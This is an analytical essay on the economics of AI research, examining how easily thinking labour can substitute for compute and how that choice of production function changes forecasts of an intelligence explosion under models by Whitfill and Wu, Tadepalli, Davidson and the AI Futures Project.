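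I think the answer depends mainly on whether better thinking can keep raising x. Suppose a lab needs near-frontier experiments and labour in fixed proportions, and experiments are the scarcer of the two. If x never changes, a thousand times the labour on the same chips adds nothing. But if x grows with the 0.3 power of labour, the lab learns as much as it would from about eight times as many near-frontier experiments, and its research effort grows by the same factor. Research effort could keep growing with labour for as long as that relationship held. Presumably it would eventually fail, because at some point an experiment is too small to provide any information about a frontier model.

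### What spending says

Greenblatt has made a simpler argument for a high σ: labs haven't cut compute's share of their spending as chips got cheaper. By the spending-share test, that share should have fallen if σ is below one. OpenAI reportedly spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, so compute was 59% of the two combined. If σ were 0.7 and compute had become ten times cheaper relative to wages, compute's share would have fallen from 74% to reach that level.

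This argument relies on the same pattern as Whitfill and Wu's estimate for raw compute, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. It also has the same weakness. If the input labs are buying is near-frontier experiments, that input has become more expensive, and a σ below one would lead labs to spend a larger share on compute.

Both arguments also assume that labs can freely choose the cheapest mix of inputs, which is doubtful. One commenter on Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that Anthropic would get 50% more output from doubling its researchers but only 18% more from doubling its chips. A company that minimised its costs would then spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on compute, but OpenAI's figures suggest that labs spend less on researchers than on compute. The guess may be wrong, but labs may also be unable to hire good researchers fast enough at the going wage,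 or may get discounts on large orders of chips. Changes in these conditions over the decade would bias an estimate of σ based on prices.

### Cheaper training runs and more research compute

Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had typically guessed too high. backslashN (2026) says in a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the total includes reinforcement learning. Another user in the thread points out that the largest models could still have used more than 10^26.

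If frontier training runs are smaller than outsiders thought, a lab can run more near-frontier experiments on a given stock of chips than they expected. That number could grow quickly if the lab adds chips faster than it enlarges its training runs. This would violate Whitfill and Wu's assumption of a constant ratio and make the sceptic's argument about scarce near-frontier experiments less worrying for now.

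Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says many of the recent gains in capabilities came from better algorithms and not just more compute (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which use compute, so these gains don't show that thinking has replaced compute. McCandlish still describes compute as an important foundation of AI research.

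Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies the same point to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Tadepalli takes METR to attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI. But if AI makes researchers more productive, each chip also becomes more valuable, which gives the company a strong incentive to buy proportionally more research compute. Allowing for that brings AI's own share below 50%.

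The arithmetic can be reconstructed with Greenblatt's Cobb-Douglas function, which has exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. If both inputs grow by the same proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting growth in research, and 55% of 80% is 44%. The result doesn't depend on the Cobb-Douglas form. With constant returns to scale, the marginal product of compute depends only on the ratio of the two inputs. So if the cost of compute and the value of research stay the same, a lab that gets more labour will add compute until the old ratio is restored, whatever σ is.

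Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than its accounts, and chips can be hard to get quickly. Compute that the company bought because of AI could also be counted as part of AI's contribution. METR saw internal evidence that might help, but much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Even so, Anthropic's acceleration may be weak evidence about σ, because its compute was growing too. A lab that gets ten times the labour and ten times the compute does ten times the research at any σ. With ten times the labour and the same compute, research rises 3.5-fold under Greenblatt's function but only doubles under a CES function with the same weights and a σ of 0.5.

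## Could Cobb-Douglas still be right over the long run?

A lab that suddenly gets a thousand times the labour will at first do research much as before, with most of the new workers waiting for chips. Later it may find methods that need more thinking and less compute. The best case for Cobb-Douglas is that σ, though low for any one method, rises to one once people have had time to change methods.

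### From rigid methods to a flexible function

In 1955 the economist Hendrik Houthakker described an industry of many small producers, each needing fixed amounts of labour and capital per unit of output and so unable to substitute one for the other. When wages rise, the producers that need the most labour lose money and close, so the industry as a whole uses less labour relative to capital. Houthakker proved that the industry's total output follows a Cobb-Douglas function if the producers' capacity follows a Pareto distribution, in which extreme cases are rare but not negligible.

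Charles Jones applied the idea to a single producer choosing among techniques. Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, treats each technique as an idea that works well only at a particular mix of inputs. For an AI lab, technique i would turn compute K and labour L into

$$Y_i=\min\{b_iK,\;a_iL\}$$

Here b_i is the research the technique produces per chip, and a_i is the research it produces per unit of labour. This is a Leontief function, so σ is zero for any one technique.

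Now suppose that discovering a technique means drawing a_i and b_i at random from independent Pareto distributions:

$$\Pr(a_i>x)=x^{-\alpha},\qquad \Pr(b_i>x)=x^{-\beta},\qquad x\ge 1$$

If β is 2, techniques that get twice as much from a chip are a quarter as common, at every level of quality. A technique produces more than y only if b_i exceeds y/K and a_i exceeds y/L. The draws are independent, so the two probabilities multiply:

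$$\Pr(Y_i>y)=K^{\beta}L^{\alpha}y^{-(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With N techniques to choose from, the best one produces roughly the y that only one technique is expected to beat. Setting N times the probability equal to one gives

$$Y\approx N^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}\,K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The resulting production function is Cobb-Douglas. Jones uses extreme value theory to prove a version of this result that includes a random factor for luck in the draws. In a simulation with 300 techniques, the estimated exponent on capital was 0.336, close to the theoretical value of one third.

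For example, if α = 3 and β = 2, then γ is 0.4, and a thousand times the labour on the same chips should give 63 times the research. The lab needs a technique that gets 63 times as much from each chip, which is about 4,000 times rarer. But it can accept one that gets a sixteenth as much from each unit of labour, which makes suitable techniques about 4,000 times more common. The two effects cancel at every scale, so substitution never gets harder as the lab adds labour.

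### What the derivation needs

The cancellation requires a large supply of techniques that waste labour and save chips. In the example, no technique gets less than one unit of research from a unit of labour. Once the lab has so much labour that even the most wasteful technique is affordable, it simply uses the one with the highest b_i, and more labour adds nothing. Starting from one unit of each input, and ignoring luck, the limits are roughly these:

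| Techniques known | Labour at which the gains stop | Largest gain in research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 times | 4 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 16 times |
| 1 million | 1,000 times | 63 times |
| 1 trillion | 1 million times | 4,000 times |

Each further tenfold increase in labour is useful only if the lab knows a hundred times as many techniques. In a longer simulation by Jones, the economy went from 50 techniques to nearly a million over a century. A lab with a sudden surplus of AI labour would need to find techniques much faster.

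The result also depends on the Pareto distribution's thick tail. If a_i and b_i instead follow exponential distributions, where outstanding techniques are much rarer, the same steps lead to a CES function with σ = 0.5. Starting from equal amounts of the two inputs, unlimited labour then at most doubles research. Jones justifies the choice of Pareto by noting, citing work by Samuel Kortum, that growth models based on searching for ideas need it to produce steady growth. That argument is reasonable for an economy that has grown steadily for over a century, but much weaker for AI research, where nobody has measured how techniques are distributed and growth may not be steady.

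Independence matters too. Growiec (2006), in *A new class of production functions*, lets the two draws depend on each other and gets a wider family of functions, which includes both Cobb-Douglas and CES. A small amount of dependence is enough to matter. Let both tails have exponent α, and let d measure how strongly good use of chips goes with good use of labour:

$$\Pr(a_i>u,\;b_i>v)=\left(u^{\alpha d}+v^{\alpha d}-1\right)^{-1/d}$$

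Repeating the derivation gives a CES function with ρ = −αd. With α = 2.5 and d = 0.08, ρ is −0.2, and extra labour can't raise research more than 32-fold, however many techniques the lab knows. Yet a d of 0.08 corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. The true correlation is unlikely to be exactly zero, since a well-designed research method probably saves both labour and compute. A negative correlation is also possible, and would make labour and compute substitutes.

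So the model gives a good reason to expect σ to rise as a lab changes its methods, but a weaker reason to expect it to stop at exactly 1. Jones himself calls a long-run value of 1 "somewhat arbitrary" without a theory like this.

The industry data are also inconclusive. Capital's share of income in the US economy as a whole was fairly steady between 1960 and 1996, but Jones reports significant trends of at least 0.1 percentage points a year in 22 of 35 industries. The share fell from 41% to 22% in motor vehicles and rose from about 25% to over 40% in agriculture. AI research is more like one industry than a whole economy, so steady national shares are poor evidence that Cobb-Douglas fits it. But shares can also move because bargaining power or profit margins change, even if production is Cobb-Douglas.

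### How long the long run takes

*Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2019) models firms that pay a cost whenever they change technique. In the model, σ is always higher in the long run than in the short run. Long-run σ is exactly one only under the assumption that the available techniques trade off the productivity of capital against that of labour at a constant percentage rate.

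Their model suggests that the usual estimates of σ may mix short-run and long-run values. They simulated an economy with a short-run σ of 0.2 and a long-run σ of one. An ordinary regression on the simulated data gave an estimate of 0.6, within the range of 0.4 to 0.7 that they report for US time series. A σ of 0.7 for manufacturing could therefore come from measuring partway through an adjustment towards Cobb-Douglas, but the simulation only shows that this is possible. Labour's share of income moved about 40% as much over the business cycle in their model as in US data, so the model misses much of the variation in that share.

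Jones's draft offers a formula for the path from short run to long run. Let K* and L* be the amounts of compute and labour that the lab's present methods suit best. Leaving out general technical progress, research effort is

$$F=\left[\gamma\left(\frac{K}{K^*}\right)^{\rho}+(1-\gamma)\left(\frac{L}{L^*}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}(K^*)^{\gamma}(L^*)^{1-\gamma}$$

While the methods stay the same, this is CES. If K* and L* catch up with K and L, the bracket equals one and what remains is Cobb-Douglas. The next table applies it to a lab with a thousand times its original labour and the same chips, with γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4:

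| Labour that the lab's methods suit | Research effort |
| --- | --- |
| The original amount | 4.9 times |
| 10 times the original | 12 times |
| 100 times | 24 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times |

Most of the gain comes before the lab has fully adapted, so how much a low short-run σ matters depends on how quickly the lab can make the first few changes.

In Forethought's note, Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI systems could do this in days or weeks rather than years or decades. Adjustment in León-Ledesma and Satchi's model takes many years (they plot it over 60 quarters, or 15 years). If the delay were all thinking time, workers who thought a hundred times as fast would cut 15 years to about eight weeks.

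However, a new research method is itself a research result that a lab has to test. A lab that wants to replace large training runs with small ones has to check, probably with some large runs, that the small runs predict the results of large ones. If each candidate method needs a fixed amount of compute to test, a lab with fixed chips can add techniques only at a steady rate, however fast its workers think. The table of techniques above then applies with an N that grows slowly. Davidson's timescale is more plausible for changes that a lab can test with little compute, such as faster code or a better way to divide work among agents.

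### Davidson's other arguments

Davidson also objects that estimates of ρ rest on roughly twofold changes in the input ratio, and he calls it "heroic" to extrapolate from them over many orders of magnitude. He adds that economists like CES more for its theoretical convenience than for its record in data. The extrapolation problem is a good reason to distrust a ceiling of five or six, but it counts equally against Cobb-Douglas, which also assumes a constant elasticity over that range.

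The history of AI provides a rough test over a wider range. By one estimate from 2025, the compute available for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, and the labour perhaps a thousandfold. If the two inputs matter equally today, CES with ρ = −0.4 implies that adding 1% more researchers in 2012 would have raised research effort by only 0.01%, because compute was so scarce. The figure is 0.09% with ρ = −0.2 and 0.24% with ρ = −0.1. It seems very unlikely that extra researchers added almost nothing in 2012, which is evidence against a low σ between labour and raw compute. The evidence is much weaker for near-frontier experiments, whose number changed far less.

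Davidson also works backwards from plausible maximum speeds to ρ. He rejects a maximum below 10 times today's speed, which rules out a ρ below −0.3. He finds a maximum below 30 times today's speed somewhat implausible, which makes a ρ below −0.2 doubtful.

These thresholds assume that compute and labour have equal weight. If compute's weight is 0.3, which is within the range that Besiroglu and colleagues' figures imply, a maximum of 30 corresponds to a ρ of −0.35 and a σ of 0.74. A maximum of 10 corresponds to a σ of 0.66. Somebody could therefore share Davidson's intuition about a maximum of 10 and still accept the manufacturing estimate of 0.7.

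The intuition is also fragile because the gains it relies on multiply, so errors in them compound. Suppose stopping bad experiments early cuts the compute needed by a factor of 5, choosing better experiments by a factor of 3, and writing faster code by a factor of 2. Together they make research 30 times as fast. If each factor were a third smaller, research would be only about 9 times as fast. No lab has had unlimited researchers, so nobody has measured any of these factors at the limit. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed, and thinks that position is worth exploring.

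His last argument is that a lab has several routes to better AI, each with its own ρ, and needs only one of them to work. It could extrapolate from small experiments, improve the software that turns a model into an agent, or use models to produce better training data for their successors.

Suppose, for example, that a lab's usual route to research has ρ = −0.4 and equal weights on labour and chips. Another route is Cobb-Douglas with the same weights, but nobody uses it because it is only a tenth as productive today. If the number of chips is fixed, the usual route stays ahead until labour has grown about 2,600-fold. With a million times the labour, the usual route produces 5.6 times the original research and the Cobb-Douglas route produces 100 times. An economist who studied the lab today would correctly estimate σ at 0.71 but badly underestimate how much research the lab could eventually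 produce.

But the example assumes that a route with a high σ exists, and a study of today's labs can't show that it does, because labs have no reason to use such a route yet. All the routes on Davidson's list also use compute. Generating training data means running models, and improving an agent means testing it on many tasks. If every route ends with a large training run to confirm that the improvement is real, that run can limit progress on all of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments have to grow with frontier training runs.

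Davidson now thinks ρ is probably a bit below 0, the Cobb-Douglas value assumed in an earlier report he co-wrote. His best guess for σ corresponds to a ρ between −0.2 and 0, so the ceiling could be as low as 32, or there could be no ceiling. He tentatively gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware, despite compute bottlenecks.

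### When one elasticity isn't enough

These arguments all assume that ρ is the same for every mix of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the output elasticities in their baseline model may fall over time as other inputs become bottlenecks. CES allows for that, but only at the rate implied by a constant σ.

Suppose a lab has 100 chips and knows two methods. For each chip, the first uses one unit of labour and produces one unit of research, while the second uses 100 units of labour and produces ten units of research. As labour grows from 100 to 10,000 units, the lab moves chips from the first method to the second, and each extra unit of labour adds the same amount of research. Labour and compute are perfect substitutes over that range. At 10,000 units, every chip is on the second method, and σ is zero from then on. A researcher with data only from within the range would conclude that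 compute could never be a bottleneck.

It may also be easier to replace thinking with compute than to replace compute with thinking. A lab with plenty of chips and few people can automate the search for better model designs, but that doesn't establish that a lab with few chips can make up for them with more thinking. Most of the long-run evidence concerns capital replacing labor. Machines per worker rose over the past century, and compute per employee rose in Whitfill and Wu's data. In a software intelligence explosion, compute would instead fall relative to the amount of research labor.

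The translog function, short for "transcendental logarithmic", lets σ change with the mix. It makes the logarithm of output a quadratic function of the logarithms of the inputs. With two inputs and constant returns, it is

$$\ln F=c+\ln K+\beta x-\tfrac{1}{2}\delta x^2,\qquad x=\ln\frac{L}{K}$$

where c, β and δ are now numbers to estimate. Labour's output elasticity is s = β − δx, and the elasticity of substitution is

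$$\sigma=\frac{s(1-s)}{s(1-s)+\delta}$$

If δ is zero, the translog is Cobb-Douglas. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, σ is 0.71 when the inputs are equal, 0.66 after a tenfold increase in labour and 0.27 after a hundredfold increase. These parameter values reproduce the earlier approximation to CES with ρ = −0.4, in which output falls once labour passes about 148 times its original level. The translog can therefore help detect that σ is changing within the data, but it is useless for the thousandfold changes that forecasters want to know about.

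Besiroglu and colleagues checked σ with a restricted translog and got estimates slightly above one for the tasks with the most data. They also point out that research talent has no natural unit. Changing the unit changes the fitted exponents, and with them the implied σ, unless σ is exactly one. Their finding that σ is close to one is therefore more trustworthy than any estimate of how far it is from one.

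Nested CES functions handle inputs that differ in how well they replace each other. A forecaster first combines human labour H and AI labour M into total labour, then combines the total with compute:

$$L=\left[\omega H^{\rho_1}+(1-\omega)M^{\rho_1}\right]^{1/\rho_1},\qquad F=\left[\gamma K^{\rho_2}+(1-\gamma)L^{\rho_2}\right]^{1/\rho_2}$$

AI and human researchers can then be good substitutes for each other while both remain complements to chips. For computer vision systems, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) goes further and gives each pair of inputs its own elasticity of substitution, which changes with the amounts used.

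The elasticity chosen for one level can reverse a conclusion about another. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy where AI and workers are substitutes with a σ of 2, and combines the two with physical capital. If that outer combination is Cobb-Douglas, more AI raises wages. The same is true for any outer elasticity above about 0.67, but below that, more AI lowers wages. The manufacturing estimate of 0.7 is only just above this threshold.

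A forecaster also has to decide which inputs to group together. If AI labour is grouped with human labour, and the total is a complement to compute, then the amount of compute limits output as AI labour grows. If AI labour is instead combined with compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, and that combination is a complement to human labour, then the amount of human labour limits output. Without data in which all three inputs vary separately, forecasters have to use judgement to choose between these groupings.

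Each gain in flexibility means more numbers to estimate. With constant returns to scale, the counts are:

| Function | Two inputs | Three inputs | Four inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cobb-Douglas | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| CES with one σ | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Nested CES, two inputs or groups at each level | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Translog | 3 | 6 | 10 |

A short list of an AI lab's inputs might include human researchers, the compute that runs AI researchers, the compute for experiments and the compute for training. Fitting a translog with those four inputs and a separate intercept for each of four labs would mean estimating 13 parameters from a data set the size of Whitfill and Wu's, which has 27 observations. The inputs also mostly grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

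## How much does the choice of function change forecasts of AI progress?

The data so far fit both Cobb-Douglas and functions with a ceiling on output. The choice between them determines the result of some forecasts but hardly affects others, depending largely on what the forecaster assumes about experiments.

### Conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware

Whitfill and Wu ask what happens after a lab builds an AI system that can do everything its human researchers do. Running one copy takes c units of computing power. If the lab has K_inf units for running copies, and A measures the efficiency of its algorithms, it can run AK_inf/c copies. Adding H human researchers gives

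$$L=H+\frac{AK_{\text{inf}}}{c},\qquad \frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{\phi}F(K,L)^{\lambda}$$

Hardware and human staff stay fixed, so only A can change. Better algorithms let the lab run more AI researchers, who find better algorithms. Eventually the humans become a negligible part of L, and L grows in proportion to A. Whether progress speeds up then depends on how fast research effort F grows with L, which σ determines.

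If σ is below one, F can't exceed γ^(1/ρ)K, so the right-hand side grows only as A^φ. Under Cobb-Douglas, F grows as L^(1−γ), so the right-hand side grows as A^(φ+(1−γ)λ). If σ is above one, the compute term becomes negligible next to labour and F grows in proportion to L, so the right-hand side grows as A^(φ+λ).

In each case dA/dt equals a constant, C, times A^m. The growth rate is CA^(m−1), which rises as A rises if m is above one. Starting from A = 1, the solution is then

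$$A(t)=\left[1-(m-1)Ct\right]^{-1/(m-1)}$$

and A reaches infinity at t = 1/((m−1)C). The condition for an explosion on fixed hardware therefore depends on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | What must exceed one |
| --- | --- |
| Below one (complements) | φ |
| Exactly one (Cobb-Douglas) | φ + (1−γ)λ |
| Above one (substitutes) | φ + λ |

With γ = 0.4 and λ = 0.7, φ must exceed 1, 0.58 or 0.3 respectively. Whitfill and Wu consider φ above 1 fairly implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then cause an explosion without AI.

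Empirical studies usually report a single ratio, r = λ/(1−φ), which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. An intelligence explosion requires an r above 1 if thinking and compute are substitutes, and above 1/(1−γ) under Cobb-Douglas, which is 1.67 with γ = 0.4. If they are complements, no finite r is enough. Tadepalli lists published estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Three of these four exceed the threshold for substitutes, and one exceeds the threshold for Cobb-Douglas. But estimates for language models alone range from 1.07 to 3.21, which spans the Cobb-Douglas threshold, so uncertainty about r can also change whether an explosion is predicted.

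The sudden switch at σ = 1 exaggerates the difference between nearby values of σ, because the conditions describe what happens after A has grown without limit. Suppose that φ and λ are both 0.7, that labour's output elasticity starts at 0.6, and that AI does all the research. Under Cobb-Douglas, m is 1.12 and growth accelerates for ever. With σ below one, labour's elasticity falls as labour grows, and growth starts to slow once the elasticity drops below 0.43:

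| ρ | σ | Improvement in software before growth slows | Peak growth rate relative to the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times | 1.04 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 times | 1.11 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 1.23 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times | 1.52 times |
| 0 | 1 | never slows | no limit |

A lab with a σ of 0.91 would see software improve a thousandfold before the slowdown began, which most people would call an explosion even though it does not meet the formal condition for one. Conversely, the Cobb-Douglas version meets the condition, but other limits would probably matter long before software reached infinity, which would take more than eight years if software started by improving 2.7-fold a year. After five years, software would have improved about 2,000-fold in the Cobb-Douglas version, compared with at most 260-fold at a σ of 0.71.

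### Cheaper experiments

In Whitfill and Wu's equation, better algorithms multiply the number of AI researchers but leave the number of experiments alone. Commenters on their work objected that an algorithm that halves the computing power needed to run a model may also halve the computing power needed for an experiment. The same chips could then support twice as many of both. Research effort becomes F(AK, AK_inf/c), leaving out the humans, and constant returns to scale allow A to come outside:

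$$F\left(AK,\frac{AK_{\text{inf}}}{c}\right)=A\,F\left(K,\frac{K_{\text{inf}}}{c}\right)$$

The second factor is constant, so dA/dt grows as A^(φ+λ) for any value of σ. Even if a lab needs researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, progress still explodes if φ+λ is above one, because the lab never has too much of one input and too little of the other.

This works less well if the two kinds of efficiency improve at different rates. AI labour uses computing power mainly to run models, while many experiments use it to train them, so a better algorithm could help one much more than the other. Suppose that λ is 0.7, and that φ is 0.5 for AI labour but 0.2 for experiments, so that λ + φ is 1.2 for AI labour and 0.9 for experiments. There is then an explosion if the two inputs are substitutes, but not if they are complements, because the slower one holds back the faster one. The gap might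 narrow if labs shift towards experiments that produce training data, since these consist largely of running models.

The objection fails if only near-frontier experiments count. The number of these a lab can run is still xK/T (research compute over training compute, times the extrapolation factor x). An algorithm that doubles the value of every chip doubles both the effective research compute and the effective size of the frontier model, so a lab that could run ten near-frontier experiments before the improvement can still run ten. Whitfill and Wu point out that the improvement cancels out of the ratio, so with σ below one, the lab again needs a φ above one.

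A lab could avoid this by using better algorithms to train models of the same ability at lower cost, rather than to train more capable ones. Each experiment would get cheaper, and the lab could build up a huge AI workforce before training a stronger model. This works only while research on models of a fixed ability keeps producing useful discoveries, and a lab with fast competitors might not want to wait.

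Improving x is another way out. If x grows as A^0.3, the number of useful experiments grows at that rate too, and with complements the condition becomes φ + 0.3λ > 1. The next table shows the value that φ must exceed for an explosion in each case, again with γ = 0.4 and λ = 0.7:

| Assumption about experiments | σ below one | σ equal to one | σ above one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better algorithms don't affect them | 1 | 0.58 | 0.3 |
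| They get cheaper as fast as AI labour | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Only near-frontier ones count, x constant | 1 | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| Only near-frontier ones count, x grows as A^0.3 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.3 |

A forecaster who accepts the second row doesn't need to know σ. For the other rows, we most need to know whether σ is below one and whether researchers can keep learning more from small experiments.

### More tasks or more copies

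Tadepalli's model covers an earlier stage, when AI can do only some research tasks. It combines the tasks as complements in a CES function, but AI and human labour are perfect substitutes within each task that AI can do. Progress comes from capability (the share α of tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (how much AI labour each chip supplies on those tasks).

Let L be the number of human researchers and X the amount of AI labour, measured in equivalent human researchers. If the lab divides both sensibly among tasks, its research output is

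$$R=\left[\alpha^{1/\sigma}X^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

as long as α is below X/(L+X). Above that point, humans start helping with the automated tasks and R is simply L+X. With unlimited AI labour, output approaches

$$R_{\max}=\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

The next table uses the paper's central σ of 0.61 and gives research output as a multiple of what the humans would produce by themselves:

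| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 958 | about 134,000 |

In the first row, adding AI labour barely raises output, because the human tasks limit it. In the first column, raising the share of tasks automated from 90% to 99% also has little effect, because the lab has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

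An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress. Suppose that a 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%. AI labour then grows as A^η, and the ceiling grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)). The slower of the two eventually determines how fast research output grows. Putting each into the idea production function gives an efficiency condition and a capability condition:

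$$r_E=\frac{\lambda\eta}{1-\phi}>1,\qquad r_C=\frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)(1-\phi)}>1$$

The elasticity of substitution appears only in the capability condition. AI never has to take over every task, as long as the share that only humans can do shrinks quickly.

Nobody can measure η and μ directly, because technology has no natural unit. But when research input and technology both grow at steady rates, (1−φ) times the growth of technology equals λ times the growth of research input. The two returns then become ratios of growth rates that researchers can estimate.

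Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research labour. Staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold a year, a logarithmic growth rate of 0.86. The growth rate for efficiency, 0.92, is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the estimate based on the falling cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The ratio is 1.07, barely enough for an explosion.

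For capability, the calculation starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. The model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than some length and none longer. Fitting a Pareto distribution to the lengths of METR's tasks implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Together, these figures give capability returns of 3.45.

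That estimate is well above one, but it is uncertain because the Pareto fit relies on only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. Starting the fit at one hour instead lowers the estimated capability returns to about 1.4.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence:

| Result | Share of draws |
| --- | --- |
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
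| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The paper warns against reading the 49% as a probability, which seems right because small changes to the weights shift it. The four estimates of yearly efficiency growth, in logarithms, are 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of training. Excluding it raises efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26. If it were the only relevant estimate, returns would be about 0.1 and an explosion could not happen at any σ.

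### Why σ hardly matters in Tadepalli's model

Tadepalli also calculated how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear if we knew each parameter exactly, on its own. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of it, and learning the growth of research input 11%. Learning σ would remove only 2%, even though the simulation let σ range from 0 to 0.83.

One reason σ has little effect is that it isn't part of the efficiency condition, which is the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Another is that the capability condition usually holds whatever the value of σ, though a higher σ makes it hold more easily. With the other inputs at their central values, capability returns are about 8 at a σ of 0.83, and still about 1.35 at a σ of zero, where the lab needs every task in fixed proportions.

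The ceiling also rises in Tadepalli's model, because the scarce input is human labour on tasks that AI can't do, and progress keeps reducing the number of those tasks. In Whitfill and Wu's basic model, the scarce input is a fixed stock of compute for experiments, which progress can't increase. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, which the paper calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

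Correcting this omission can reduce the 49% to zero. The correction treats Tadepalli's research output R as the labour input in a function of labour and experimental compute. If the two are complements and the number of experiments is fixed, research effort has a ceiling again. An explosion then needs a φ above one, which Tadepalli's model rules out.

If the outer function is Cobb-Douglas with γ = 0.4, both returns have to exceed 1.67 instead of 1. About 16% of draws from Tadepalli's ranges would meet the efficiency condition, and fewer would meet both conditions. The true share would probably be lower, because experimental compute also grew over the period, so staff numbers alone understate the research input behind past progress.

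However, if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed for AI labour, adding experiments to the model creates no new bottleneck and leaves Tadepalli's result roughly unchanged. So the 2% is a good guide to how much σ between research tasks matters, but it doesn't measure how much σ between thinking and experiments matters.

### How forecasting models handle bottlenecks

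GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, has the same structure of complementary tasks. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), GATE and an earlier model by Davidson both divide AI research and development into many tasks. They calculate research input from the share of tasks that AI has automated, the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI workers. An idea production function turns this input into software efficiency, which they multiply by training compute to get effective compute.

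According to Tadepalli, GATE sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.61, with a range of 0.17 to 0.83, and Davidson's model uses 0.67. In Tadepalli's formula, if AI supplied unlimited labour for half of all tasks, research output would rise 2.3-fold with σ at 0.17, 5.9-fold at 0.61 and 59-fold at 0.83.

Nobody has estimated σ between AI research tasks, so the central values, 0.61 and 0.67, come from studies of labour and capital in the wider economy. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation. With its median settings, GATE predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034, while Davidson's model, updated with newer data, gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The values of σ are probably too close to explain much of that gap.

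The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, puts more emphasis on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In its three-stage model, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers' taste, and then improves itself without human help. Better coding speeds up experiments, but it matters less and less as the project runs short of experimental compute, as happens when inputs are complements. Under Cobb-Douglas, 1% more coding labour would increase research output by the same percentage at every stage.

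Taste can get around this bottleneck because it makes each experiment more valuable. If taste multiplies research effort and grows as A^τ, progress explodes when φ + τλ is above one, even if F has hit its ceiling. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, τ has to exceed 0.71. The forecasters therefore think that whether the fastest explosions happen depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

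They also adjusted the model's results by judgement. In the December 2025 version, Eli Lifland's settings gave a 43% chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, partly because the model leaves out any shift towards research that needs less compute. The long-run argument for Cobb-Douglas rests on this kind of substitution, which here affected the forecast through Lifland's adjustment instead of a model parameter.

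### The November 2026 forecasts

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) changed how the model predicts automated coding. The earlier version extrapolated METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon would correspond to full automation. The preferred new method takes the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtracts one so that zero means no help, and extrapolates how fast the remainder doubles. The change made the forecasts only slightly earlier.

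METR found that Anthropic's progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, and this finding had a much larger effect. Zvi Mowshowitz gives METR's plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change in the rate of progress.

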